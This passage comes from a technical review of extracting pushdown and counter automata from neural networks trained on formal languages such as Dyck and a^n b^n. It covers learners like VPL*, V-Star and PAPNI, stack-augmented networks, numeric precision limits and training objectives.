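The 9,535 acceptances are 79 per cent of the ill-nested strings tried, but this does not estimate how often the transformer accepts such strings in general, because the learner picks its strings partly in response to earlier answers, and each acceptance leads it to try more strings of a similar form. In the VPL\* run, which tried a different mix of strings, the figure was 42 per cent. Da Silva and Yovine say that a proper estimate would need a separate sample of ill-nested strings from a fixed distribution.

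The hybrid learner's grammar for the transformer had 259 rules instead of two, and most of them were unreachable or duplicates. It agreed with the two-rule grammar on the trees in the comparison sample that encoded well-nested strings. Reducing it to a smallest equivalent grammar is hard because visibly pushdown languages, unlike regular languages, do not generally have a unique minimal automaton.

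da Silva and Yovine also tried a version of the transformer in which each position could draw only on earlier symbols. It rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and both learners correctly returned an automaton with one state. Extraction thus exposed this failure at once, with no need for ill-nested strings, because the network was wrong on strings that the gate lets through.

### When nobody has labelled the pushes and pops

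All of this assumes that the alphabet has been divided correctly. If someone marked b as neutral in a^n b^n, no string containing an a would be well-nested, and VPL\* would reject every such string without running the network. The correct division is obvious for brackets but may not be for a network trained on an unfamiliar format.

Jia and Tan designed V-Star to infer the division. It learns the input format of a program, such as a JSON parser, from a few valid example strings, and answers membership queries by running the program and checking for errors. It looks for pairs of symbols that nest. In the arithmetic expression `(1)`, for example, repeating both brackets gives `((1))`, which is still valid, but repeating only one gives an invalid string. V-Star can also find pairs that are several characters long, such as the opening and closing tags of XML. It then learns a visibly pushdown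 automaton with an algorithm modelled on L\*, without using trees, and tests each hypothesis on strings sampled using the examples.

Jia and Tan prove that if a visibly pushdown language has single-character push and pop symbols, and each push symbol has its own pop symbol, then some finite set of examples is enough for V-Star to find a division that permits exact learning. The proof gives no way to tell whether a given set is enough. In their experiments on formats including JSON, XML and Lisp's bracketed expressions, V-Star was more accurate than GLADE and ARVADA, two earlier tools that learn context-free grammars from programs.

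V-Star needs only accept-or-reject answers, so a trained network could replace the program. But a network may not apply rules as consistently as a parser does. If it accepts `(()` as readily as `(())`, V-Star loses the contrast it uses to identify a nesting pair. V-Star might therefore fail to recognise the brackets as a pair when run on the Dyck-1 transformer, which accepted thousands of strings with surplus opening brackets.

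PAPNI, which Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025), in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, introduced, keeps the assumption that the division is known but does without queries. It learns from a fixed set of strings labelled valid or invalid. First it discards every ill-nested string. In the rest, it replaces each pop symbol with a pair that also names the push symbol it closes:

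```
([])   →   (   [   ]/[   )/(
([)]   →   (   [   )/[   ]/(
```

The new symbols contain all the information a stack would supply, much as MinOCA's tags contain the results of zero tests. A finite automaton can reject the second string as soon as it reads `)/[`, and for Dyck-2 it needs only one state besides the reject state. PAPNI learns this automaton with RPNI, a standard algorithm that merges the states of a tree-shaped automaton as OPNI does. PAPNI then adds a stack that rejects ill-nested strings.

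The drawback is that PAPNI needs a larger alphabet. Dyck-4 has eight symbols, but PAPNI works with 20 (four opening brackets and 16 pairs), and the training strings should ideally cover all of them.

Muškardin and Burgstaller tested PAPNI on 13 languages, including Dyck languages, languages of the form X^n Y^n and simple arithmetic expressions. For each language, they trained on about 5,000 random strings and tested on about 5,000 others. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted strings that are valid with the share of valid strings that are accepted. PAPNI reached a perfect 1.0 on seven languages, and inspection showed that those seven automata were exactly right. Its lowest score was 0.6, on a language with only ten valid strings in the training set. RPNI without the preprocessing scored lower on all 13.

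Muškardin and Burgstaller suggest applying PAPNI to recurrent networks. The network would label the training strings, and PAPNI would not need access to the network's state. But PAPNI discards ill-nested strings before learning, which is harmless only if the network that supplies the labels rejects them all. If the Dyck-1 transformer had supplied the labels, PAPNI would have discarded all 9,535 strings that the transformer wrongly accepted.

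## Reading a pushdown automaton out of a network with an external stack

VPL\* and PAPNI do the bracket matching themselves, so a grammar they return may describe a stack that the network does not have. The opposite approach is to give the network an external stack before training. Its memory can then be read directly, and extraction only has to recover the controller, which determines when to push and pop. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) trained such networks and extracted pushdown automata from them.

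### A stack with fractional pushes and pops

The controller is a small recurrent network. At each step it receives the input symbol I, its own previous state S and a reading R from the top of the stack. From these it computes a new state and an action between −1 and 1. In the "third-order" version, each weight belongs to one combination of a state unit, a stack symbol and an input symbol:

```
S_i(t+1) = σ( Σ W_ijkl · S_j(t) · R_k(t) · I_l(t) + θ_i )
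```

A second set of weights computes the stack action in the same way. A pushdown automaton's transition also depends on the current state, the input symbol and the top stack symbol, so a single weight can represent a single transition rule.

An ordinary stack does not work with gradient descent, because a tiny change in the weights either has no effect on the stack or abruptly turns one operation into another. Sun and colleagues therefore gave every symbol on the stack a length between 0 and 1. A positive action pushes that length of the current input symbol, and a negative action removes that length from the top. The controller always reads the top unit of length, which may include parts of several symbols. In one of their examples, the action is −0.86:

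```
          stack, bottom to top                  reading
before    a 0.32   a 0.20   b 0.70   a 0.40     a 0.40, b 0.60
after     a 0.32   a 0.20   b 0.24              a 0.52, b 0.24
```

The pop removes the whole top a and 0.46 of the b below it. If the controller read only the top symbol, its reading would jump from a to b when the last of the a was removed. Reading a fixed length makes the change gradual.

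### One error for the state and the stack

At the end of a valid string, one chosen state unit should be at 1 and the stack should be empty. An invalid string should fail at least one of these conditions, but nobody can say in advance how much it should leave on the stack. Sun and colleagues combined the two conditions in one error function, where S is the final value of the chosen unit and L the final length of the stack:

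```
E = (v + L − S)²      valid string:    v = 1
                      invalid string:  v = min(0, S − L)
```

For a valid string, the error is zero only if S = 1 and L = 0. For an invalid string, it is zero whenever S is no greater than L. A string that ends with S = 0.9 and L = 0.2 has an error of 0.09 if it is valid and 0.49 if it is invalid. After training, the network accepts a string if S − L is above 0.5.

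The controller thus has to learn its states and how to use the stack at the same time, from one label per string. The exact gradient would depend on everything the stack had held, so Sun and colleagues approximated it using only the top and bottom symbols of the current reading.

### Rounding the controller

The extraction turns the continuous network into a discrete machine:

1. Round every action to −1, 0 or 1, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. The stack then holds only whole symbols.
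2. Reduce the controller's states to a finite set, either by clustering the state vectors that occur on correctly classified strings or by rounding each unit to a few levels.
3. Start from the initial state and an empty stack, feed in every possible symbol, and record each new combination of state and stack reading. Continue until no new combinations appear.
4. Test the result on strings, and round more finely if it makes mistakes.
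5. Merge equivalent states. No general algorithm finds the smallest pushdown automaton, but here each triple of input symbol, stack reading and action can count as a single letter. The standard method for minimising finite automata then applies.

Sun and colleagues used this procedure on three languages:

| Language | State units | Training strings | Trained network | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
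| Dyck-1 | 3 | 50, up to length 8 | No errors up to length 20, but errors on longer strings | Correct on the strings of length 50 to 100 that the network got wrong; 4 states |
| a^n b^n | 5 | 27, plus misclassified strings added in five rounds | No errors up to length 20 or on 20 random strings up to length 160 | 6 states, reduced to 4 |
| Palindromes with a marked centre | 4 | 363 up to length 5, plus extra valid strings | 4 errors on the 29,523 strings up to length 9 | No errors on the 21,523,359 strings up to length 15; 12 states, reduced to 7 |

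In the Dyck-1 automaton, one state does nearly all the pushing and popping. The other three only start the run and check at the end that the stack is empty.

The extracted automata often classified unseen strings better than their networks did, because rounding stops small errors from adding up. On the palindrome `ababcbaba`, the network pushed the first four letters with lengths between 0.97 and 1, along with 0.08 of the c, which it should not have pushed. Its four pops were 1.00, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.28. The stack still had a length of 1.08 at the end, so the network rejected a valid string. In the rounded version, every push and pop has a length of exactly 1. An automaton that removes the network's errors in this way may not describe the network accurately.

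### What the palindromes required

Only the palindromes test the stack properly, since a counter is enough for the other two languages. They are also harder to learn, because the same input and stack reading require a push before the centre and a pop after it. Second- and third-order networks both failed. Sun and colleagues succeeded after giving the action a separate weight for each combination of input symbol, stack reading and on-off pattern of the four state units.

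They also trained the controller to enter a "trap" state as soon as no continuation could make a string valid. This hint requires knowing the language in advance, which limits the claim that the network learned the language from examples, but the network can still be studied.

The extracted automaton is correct, but it has six states and a trap, while the simplest one known to Sun and colleagues has two states and a trap. Before the centre of the string, the extracted automaton uses its states to record whether the latest letter was a or b, although that letter is already on top of the stack.

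The trap state is partly an assumption. Sun and colleagues stopped following each path when it reached a trap, then drew the trap as a state with no way out. But the rounded network sometimes left the trap, and it ended outside it on `bbcbabacabab`, which is invalid from the fifth symbol. The test on 21.5 million strings also stopped each string at the first trap, whereas the test of the unrounded network ran every string to its end. Rounding may therefore not be the only reason the errors disappeared. Three of the unrounded network's four errors were valid strings that left too much on the stack, which rounding would fix, but the fourth was an invalid string, and stopping at the trap might have corrected that error.

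### A stack that is discrete from the start

*The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (Mali, Ororbia and Giles, 2019) builds the rounding into the network. The network's state units output 0 or 1, its action units output −1, 0 or 1, and its stack holds whole symbols even during training.

They also did the reverse of extraction, writing known transition rules into the weights before training. For a rule that leads from state j to state i on a given input and stack symbol, they gave a large positive value to the weight that turns on unit i and a large negative value to the weight that keeps unit j on. Training could still adjust these weights.

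The networks learned from about 4,000 strings of up to 21 symbols, and the test strings had up to 60. The table gives the average percentage of errors on the test strings.

| Language | LSTM | 1993 design | Neural state pushdown automaton, third-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes | 12.58 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| a^n b^n | 13.26 | 15.25 | 0.01 |
| a^(n+m) b^n c^m | 10.56 | 55.28 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, apparently Dyck-2 | 97.88 | 29.21 | 0.88 |

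The LSTM's 97.88 per cent error rate on brackets is far worse than guessing between accept and reject, so this result probably comes from a stricter score or an unbalanced test set.

When Mali and colleagues set the weights entirely by hand, the network made no errors on palindromes, a^n b^n or two related languages, even at length 960. This confirms that a discrete stack does not accumulate errors, but it is not evidence about learning. Mali and colleagues did not extract an automaton from the trained networks in the table. Those networks, too, had been given rules in advance, so an extracted automaton would partly reproduce those rules.

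### Stacks that average their operations

Many later networks use a different continuous stack, which Joulin and Mikolov introduced in 2015. The controller divides its weight between the possible operations, and the new stack is the weighted average of their results. With only pushes and pops, and with n as the value to push, the update is:

```
top cell:     s_0  ←  push · n        +  pop · s_1
other cells:  s_i  ←  push · s_(i−1)  +  pop · s_(i+1)
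```

Suppose the stack holds 0.8 on top of 0.2, and the controller pushes 0.5 with weight 0.9 and pops with weight 0.1. The new stack is 0.47, 0.72, 0.18. The imprecise push has blurred every cell, whereas on the 1993 stack it would only have added a slightly thin layer at the top. DuSell and Chiang (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, call the blurring design superposition and the layered one stratification. With stratification, gradients can be zero, so training sometimes gets stuck and has to restart from new random weights.

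Superposition stacks let very small networks learn Dyck-2, on which plain LSTMs of the same size fail. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks with eight hidden units and one number per stack cell on 5,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of 52 to 100. In all ten runs, a simple recurrent network with a stack predicted at least 99.96 per cent of the Dyck-2 test strings without error. The median for a plain LSTM was 1 per cent. On Dyck-3, eight of the ten runs were perfect and the other two scored zero, so the networks did not always learn to use the stack. With 12 hidden units, five numbers per cell and more training data, all ten runs exceeded 99 per cent on Dyck-6.

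Suzgun and colleagues traced the mechanism by plotting the memory. One network, whose memory could rotate as well as pop, used one operation for `(`, another for `[` and a third for both closing brackets. It kept a value of about 0.45 at the bottom of the used part of the memory, apparently to mark an empty stack. Extracting a pushdown automaton from such a network would require clustering the values in the memory as well as the controller's states, because the designers have not fixed a stack alphabet.

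The blurring became apparent on longer strings. In *Recognizing Long Grammatical Sequences Using Recurrent Networks*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2020) trained networks on strings of up to 55 symbols and tested the best ones on much longer strings. The scores are percentages of strings correctly classified.

| Network | Dyck-2, length 120 | Dyck-2, length 160 | Dyck-3, length 120 | Dyck-3, length 160 |
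|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joulin and Mikolov's stack network | 85 | 50 | 87 | 60 |
| Improved stack, simple controller | 86.5 | 53 | 88.2 | 60 |
| Improved stack, multiplicative controller | 92 | 90 | 91 | 91 |

In the multiplicative controller, the input symbol changes how the previous state affects the next one, which approximates the higher-order weights of the 1993 design. Some decline is expected with any superposition stack, because even if the controller gives the right operation a weight of 0.99 at every step, the fully correct stack has a weight of 0.37 after 100 steps.

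Mali and colleagues mention extracting a minimal pushdown automaton as an aim but do not attempt it. Rounding the stack actions, as was done in 1993, would be a useful first step. If a network that fails at length 160 succeeds after rounding, its controller had learned the right rules and the failure came only from the unrounded actions. If it still fails, the rules are probably wrong.

### When the network does more than its stack

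The stacks described so far hold one version of their contents at a time, even if that version is blurred. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton may have several possible moves at each step, and it accepts if any sequence of moves succeeds. Recognizing palindromes without a marked centre requires this, because the machine has to guess where the middle is. DuSell and Chiang's 2020 network has a stack that follows every possible sequence of moves at once and gives each a weight, which takes time cubic in the string's length. At each step, the controller sets the weights of the automaton's transitions and receives the resulting probability of each symbol being on top of the stack. The network learned Dyck-2 quickly, as did the two deterministic stack networks it was compared with, but it sometimes did worse than they did on strings longer than those in training.

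Such a network contains an explicit pushdown automaton with a table of transition weights, which seems ideal for extraction, but the controller can change the table at every step in response to what it reads from all the sequences of moves together. One sequence can therefore affect another, which cannot happen in an ordinary pushdown automaton. DuSell and Chiang (2023) prove in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* that this lets their networks recognise every context-free language and every finite intersection of context-free languages.

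For example, a^n b^n c^n is the intersection of two languages whose strings have a's, then b's, then c's. One requires equally many a's and b's, and the other requires equally many b's and c's. In the network, some sequences of moves can check the first condition while others check the second, and the controller accepts only if both checks succeed. The proof allows infinite weights so that the controller can switch transitions off completely, but a trained network also learned a language that is not context-free. With three states and three stack symbols, it learned w#w, in which the same string of 0s and 1s appears on both sides of a marker. A network with three separate superposition stacks failed to learn this language, and no network learned the version without the marker.

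A network can also store information in the probabilities of its stack reading, beyond what the discrete stack symbols encode. DuSell and Chiang trained a network with two automaton states and three stack symbols on marked palindromes over as many as 200 different letters. After reading one letter, a pushdown automaton of that size can be in at most 14 configurations, because it can push any of three symbols, replace the top with any of three, or pop, and end in either state. It therefore cannot distinguish 200 first letters. The network nevertheless learned the task by storing letters in the probabilities of its stack reading, which consists of six numbers, one for each pair of state and stack symbol. In a network trained on 40 letters, the readings that preceded the same letter formed a cluster. Rounding each reading to its most likely stack symbol would erase this information, and the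 extracted automaton would fail.

Even with a deterministic stack, a network may not rely on the stack if its controller is an LSTM, which can keep a counter in its cell state. An experimenter can check how much the network relies on the stack by editing the stack's contents. After `([`, for example, replacing the top of the stack with the value stored for `(` should make the network predict `)` instead of `]`. If the prediction does not change, the controller must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

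### Gains and costs of building the stack in

A built-in stack reduces extraction to a small finite-state problem. In the 1993 design, three or four state units were enough to recover correct automata for Dyck-1 and marked palindromes.

However, the designer decides in advance what the memory can do. The 1993 network can push only the current input symbol, and no more than one per step, so it cannot recognize some deterministic context-free languages. Success with such a network is also no evidence that an LSTM or a transformer develops its own stack.

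There has been little practical reason to use these networks outside research on formal languages. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, Mali and colleagues' best stack network only matched an LSTM, with both at a perplexity of 115 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word). DuSell and Chiang's best network reached 120.1, a modest improvement on their LSTM's 125.9. It combined nondeterminism with vectors stored on the stack, so its automaton would be among the hardest to extract.

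## How limited precision bounds what an extracted machine can claim

A one-counter automaton for a^n b^n is correct for every n. The network it was extracted from stores its count with a fixed number of digits, and training sets the network's weights only approximately, so the two must disagree at some length. The length and direction of the disagreement depend on the kind of error in the network's counter.

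### Uneven steps and leaking memory

Suppose each a adds 0.99 to a cell and each b subtracts 0.98, the example of imprecise counting that Weiss and colleagues give. Suppose also that the network accepts when the cell finishes less than 0.5 from zero. On a^n b^n the cell finishes at 0.01n, so the network rejects these strings from n = 50. One more b brings the cell to 0.01n − 0.98, so the network accepts a^n b^(n+1) for every n from 49 to 147. For larger n, acceptance requires two extra b's, then three, with one more for about every 98 a's.

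The trained LSTM that went wrong just after n = 256 also accepted one b too many, which fits the mismatch of about 0.002 estimated earlier.

A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different error. If the gate has a constant value f and the steps are exactly 1 and −1, the cell finishes a^n b^n at

```
−(1 − f^n)² / (1 − f)   ≈   −(1 − f) n²
```

This is a special case of a formula that El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues derive for networks with a single ReLU unit in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (2023). In their formula, the weight on the unit's previous value corresponds to f. The error grows with the square of n because each step removes a fixed share of the cell's value, which is larger when n is larger. With f = 0.999, the cell finishes at −0.474 for n = 22 and at −0.518 for n = 23, so the network fails at n = 23.

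Gates that look saturated can still leak enough to make a counter fail. A gate with an input of 10, as in the earlier LSTM counter, has a value of about 0.99995. That counter wrongly rejects a^n b^n once n reaches 106. For the counter to be correct at n = 1,000, its forget gate must be within 0.0000005 of 1, which requires an input of about 14.5.

The two faults leave different patterns of errors:

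| | Steps of 0.99 and −0.98 | Forget gate of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| First a^n b^n rejected | n = 50 | n = 23 |
| Accepted in its place | One b too many | One b too few |
| Off by two b's | From about n = 148 | From n = 40 |
| `ab` repeated 100 times | Finishes at 1.00 | Finishes at −0.09 |
| After a very long run of a's | No upper limit | The cell levels off at 1,000, and about 693 b's empty it |

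The row for repeated `ab` is the most useful for telling uneven steps from a leak. Uneven steps produce the same error whatever order the symbols come in, whereas a leak causes the most error when the count stays high for a long time.

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*. They built strings of 2,000 brackets that repeat j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, with j between 10 and 1,000. Their single-cell LSTMs did better when j was small, as expected if the count leaks. With j = 500, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the 1,000th symbol, where the brackets balance, so their counts had reached zero too early. Most ReLU networks failed at the 1,000th symbol, with some of the count left over.

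### What the number format allows

Even a perfect counter stops counting correctly when its number format runs out of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 2^24. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives a result that rounds back to 2^24.

| Format | Unit steps exact up to | tanh(c) rounds to 1 from a count of |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 16,777,216 | 10 |
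| 16-bit | 2,048 | 5 |
| bfloat16 | 256 | 4 |

The bfloat16 format, common in training large networks, also has 16 bits but uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. A perfect counter in this format stops increasing at 256, so it accepts a^300 b^256. The trained LSTM's last correct value was also n = 256, but this is a coincidence, because at larger n the LSTM accepted too many b's, whereas a stuck counter accepts too few. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic could not explain the LSTM's failure either. Near 256, 32-bit floats are about 0.000015 apart, so rounding the cell at each of 512 steps adds a total error of at most 0.004.

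The last column of the table concerns the LSTM's output, o_t ∘ tanh(c_t). In 32-bit arithmetic, cell values of 10 and 11 produce the same output, even though the stored values differ. This loss affects comparisons between two large counts but not tests for zero.

Rounding also lets an LSTM with finite weights have exact unit steps and a forget gate of exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x is above about 17, and tanh(x) does so above about 9.

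Stacks exceed the available precision much sooner than counters. Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding of a stack uses two binary digits per push, so a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about 15 pushes. The strict limit is slightly lower, because the value after 13 zeros needs 25 significant digits and the format holds 24. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-designed network for Dyck-2 that stores its stack as a whole number in base 3, with the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. In 32-bit arithmetic this number is exact for any 15 open brackets, since 3^15 is below 2^24 and 3^16 is above it. The limit in 64-bit arithmetic is 33.

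A 32-bit number can hold a count of over 16 million or a stack of about 15 brackets. So a pushdown automaton extracted from a network that stores its stack in a single number needs a depth limit, even if every weight is perfect.

### Why training stops short of an exact counter

Suzgun and colleagues concluded from their Dyck-1 results that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting", but their longest test strings had 100 symbols. In 2022 experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues trained ten single-cell LSTMs on the same kind of data and tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. The LSTMs were nearly perfect up to length 100, but none got any of the long strings entirely right. Their first error came after 917 symbols on average. The GRUs also failed on every long string, after 473 symbols on average. Only a ReLU network got any long strings right, and it managed 4 per cent of them.

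In the LSTMs, lower validation loss went with a later first error. However, the loss fell more and more slowly, and extending a subset of the runs from 30 to 100 passes over the data brought no further benefit. A possible explanation is that σ is nearly flat for large inputs. At an input of 10, its slope is about 0.00005, so gradient descent barely changes the gate, although the gate still leaks enough to fail at n = 106.

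For simpler networks, the conditions for exact counting are known precisely. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied a linear network with one unit. At each step, the network multiplies its state by U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. They proved that the network recognises the strings with equally many opening and closing brackets, in any order, if and only if a/b = −1 and U = 1. These conditions can be derived from three short strings. The state must be zero after `()` and after `)(`, so b = −Ua and a = −Ub, which give U² = 1. It must not be zero after `((`, which excludes U = −1.

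They trained such networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets. The weights came closer to the two conditions as the strings got longer, but generally did not meet them. Training on longer strings makes a given mismatch add more to the training loss, but a mismatch that matters only at lengths beyond the training set adds nothing to it.

A more serious problem in the ReLU study was that the exact weights did not give the lowest loss. A single ReLU unit counts correctly, ignoring surplus closing brackets, if a = −b, a is positive and U = 1. El-Naggar and colleagues varied a and U in small steps around these values. The exact weights made no errors on strings of 1,000 symbols, but nearby inexact weights had a lower loss on the validation strings. Those strings had at most 50 symbols and an average depth of about 4, compared with 27 for the 1,000-symbol strings, so an error that grows with depth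 had little effect on the loss.

Training that started from the exact weights moved the networks away from the correct counter they already had. In the runs that converged, the average share of long Dyck-1 strings processed without error fell from 100 per cent to 1.2 per cent with squared-error loss and 2.9 per cent with cross-entropy.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found the same conflict in LSTMs. They built a three-cell LSTM for a^n b^n by hand, using the method of Weiss and colleagues with weights of 127 to saturate the gates. It was correct on every test string up to n = 1,500. They call it correct for any n, though 32-bit arithmetic limits this to n = 16,777,216. They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, on strings with n up to 21. The network with the lowest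 validation loss was correct up to n = 72, then began to accept a^n b^(n−1).

The table compares the lowest training loss found in the neighbourhood of each network. L1 and L2 are standard penalties on the size of the weights, here with a coefficient of 0.1.

| Objective | Near the hand-built LSTM | Near the best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
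| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy hardly distinguishes the exact counter from the inexact one, because long strings are so rare in the data. The penalties on large weights strongly favour the inexact counter, because the exact one needs large weights to saturate its gates. Only the last objective, minimum description length (MDL), favours the exact counter. MDL adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. Weights are encoded as fractions, so 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes many even though it is smaller.

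Lan and colleagues examined only random two-dimensional slices of the space of weights around each network, so a better inexact solution could exist elsewhere. Description length also has no gradient, so ordinary training cannot minimize it. In 2021 they had therefore used a genetic algorithm, which changed both the weights and the connections of small networks and kept those with the shortest description. Given 500 strings, the algorithm found a network for a^n b^n in which one unit adds exactly 1 for each a and subtracts exactly 1 for each b. They could follow the network's values by hand and prove it correct for every n. For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations with three runs each, and none was perfect on the test strings.

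Even these proofs assume exact arithmetic. The evolved network for a^n b^n c^n has a counter that moves in thirds, which binary numbers can only approximate. Just before the last c, the network's output for "end of string" should be exactly 0, and its output for c is only about 0.0000003. In 32-bit arithmetic, a rounding error of one millionth in the wrong direction would make the network predict the end one symbol early.

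Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages, starting each search from a perfect network. Measured by how far the final network's test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum, the results on three of them were:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
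| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |

These figures come from a genetic search that could also change the architecture. Gradient descent from perfect weights produced a smaller excess, 1.0 to 5.0 per cent on Dyck-1. Both experiments test whether an objective preserves a correct counter, which is easier than finding one. In 2021 the genetic search failed to find a stack for Dyck-2 when it started from random networks.

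Research on current recurrent models has concentrated on a coarser failure, in which predictions can deteriorate sharply beyond the training length. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) attribute this failure in language models such as Mamba-2 to states that never arose in training. In one Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048-token sequences, the spread of the state's values had almost doubled by position 8,192. To remedy this, they start some training sequences from the final state of another sequence instead of from zero. About 500 further training steps of this kind, 0.1 per cent of the original training, let models trained on 2,048-token sequences work on sequences of 128,000 tokens.

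The remedy would probably expose a counting network to larger counts, but it does not make the steps equal. It keeps average prediction quality from declining with length, and an off-by-one count barely changes an average over ordinary text.

Generalisation can also fail when the task needs no counter. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to track five coloured balls as their owners swap them. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states could track them. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, the larger recurrent model got all five balls right in 99.4 per cent of cases with 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1 per cent with 20 to 40. With 40 to 80 swaps, even the best models were near chance. Failure on long strings is therefore not, on its own, evidence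 that a network lacked the right kind of memory.

### Is the network only a finite automaton?

Strictly speaking, every network discussed so far is a finite automaton, because it runs at finite precision. An LSTM with ten cells passes twenty numbers from one step to the next. In 32-bit arithmetic, these can take at most 2^640 combinations of values, so a large enough transition table would describe the LSTM completely. Weiss and colleagues use limited precision to classify the tanh network as finite-state, yet they credit the LSTM with unbounded counting. One can fairly ask why the argument should apply to the tanh network but not to the LSTM.

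Dave and colleagues argue that for strings up to any fixed length, a tanh network can encode a^n b^n c^n entirely in transitions between stable states, as a finite automaton would. Every experiment tests strings only up to some maximum length, so no set of results can rule out this description.

One reply is that extra digits extend some networks' counting range much more than others'. If a cell counts by adding 1, each extra binary digit doubles its range. With the same weights, the hand-built LSTM of Lan and colleagues would count to about nine quadrillion in 64-bit arithmetic. A state that halves its distance from 1 each time it reads an a gains only one more count per digit. It gets stuck after 24 a's in 32-bit arithmetic and after 53 in 64-bit arithmetic. The LSTM's weights specify a counting procedure, and the number format limits only how far it can count, whereas a transition table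 would need new states for every new count. This is a reason to call the hand-built LSTM a counter machine with limited storage, in the same sense as a program that counts with a 32-bit integer.

The reply does not automatically apply to trained LSTMs, which usually fail at counts well below the limit set by the number format. More digits would not help them, because the error is in the weights. For these networks, the better argument for a counter is that it predicts their behavior on longer strings. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues was trained on a^n b^n only up to n = 100. A finite automaton fitted to those strings, with no extra states, rejects every longer one, while a counter fitted to them accepts them all. The LSTM matched the counter for the next 156 values of n.

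A third reply is based on description length. A finite automaton for n up to 256 has 513 states and a reject state, and listing its transitions and accepting states takes nearly 10,000 bits. The five-state one-counter automaton takes about 80 bits, plus about 17 more to specify the size of an uneven step to five decimal places. Its description is about a hundred times shorter, and the advantage grows with n.

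These replies show that "finite automaton" can be true of a network and still be a poor description of how it works. They do not show that a physical network recognises a non-regular language, because no physical network does. The objection is much stronger when the range is short. Describing a GRU that is correct up to n = 12 takes an automaton with 25 states and a reject state, and without a readable counter in the GRU's state, there is little reason to prefer another description.

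Some exact counters are finite automata. He and Wu describe LSTMs and state space models as reading a graded state that drifts with length, and argue that exact counting needs discrete cycles. Three cycles of 7, 8 and 9 states that advance on each `a` return to their starting positions together only after 504 steps, so they distinguish 504 counts without drift. The hand-built LSTM, however, counts exactly without cycles, up to the limit of its number format. If a network had learned the three cycles, an automaton with a cyclic count would describe it better than an unbounded counter, because the network would be in the same state after 504 `a`s as after none.

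### Three descriptions of one LSTM

The table compares the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n with a bounded automaton, a drifting counter, and an ideal counter. The bounded automaton accepts a^n b^n for n up to 256 and nothing else. The drifting counter, measured in units of its downward step, adds 1.00195 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and accepts if it finishes less than 0.5 from zero. It and the ideal counter also check the order of the letters. The LSTM entries follow the pattern that Weiss and colleagues report, assuming that the errors they saw just above n = 256 continue to n = 300.

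| String | LSTM | Bounded automaton | Drifting counter | Ideal counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^100 b^100 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, at 0.195 | Accepts |
| a^100 b^101 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, at −0.805 | Rejects |
| a^256 b^256 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, at 0.499 | Accepts |
| a^256 b^257 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, at −0.501 | Rejects |
| a^300 b^300 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, at 0.585 | Accepts |
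| a^300 b^301 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts, at −0.415 | Rejects |

At n = 100 and n = 256, all three descriptions fit. At n = 300, the drifting counter is right about both strings, the bounded automaton about one, and the ideal counter about neither.

Part of this agreement comes from the fit, because the step of 1.00195 was chosen to make the counter fail just after n = 256. The direction of the error is better evidence, because a leaking forget gate with otherwise equal steps would have produced a string with too few b's. Nobody appears to have checked the drifting counter's other predictions. It should accept a^n b^(n+1) up to n = 769 and then switch to a^n b^(n+2), and it should finish a^1000 b^1000 at 1.95, nearly two steps too high.

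The drifting counter is also an exact machine for another language. Multiplying its steps by 100,000 turns them into whole numbers, 100,195 up and 100,000 down. A general counter machine can take steps of that size, although it needs extra states to test whether the result is within 50,000 of zero. The language it recognises is also non-regular, but its strings have about 1.00195 b's for every a as n grows. No one trained the LSTM on that language or would call it the rule the LSTM was learning.

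### Reporting the network and reporting the rule

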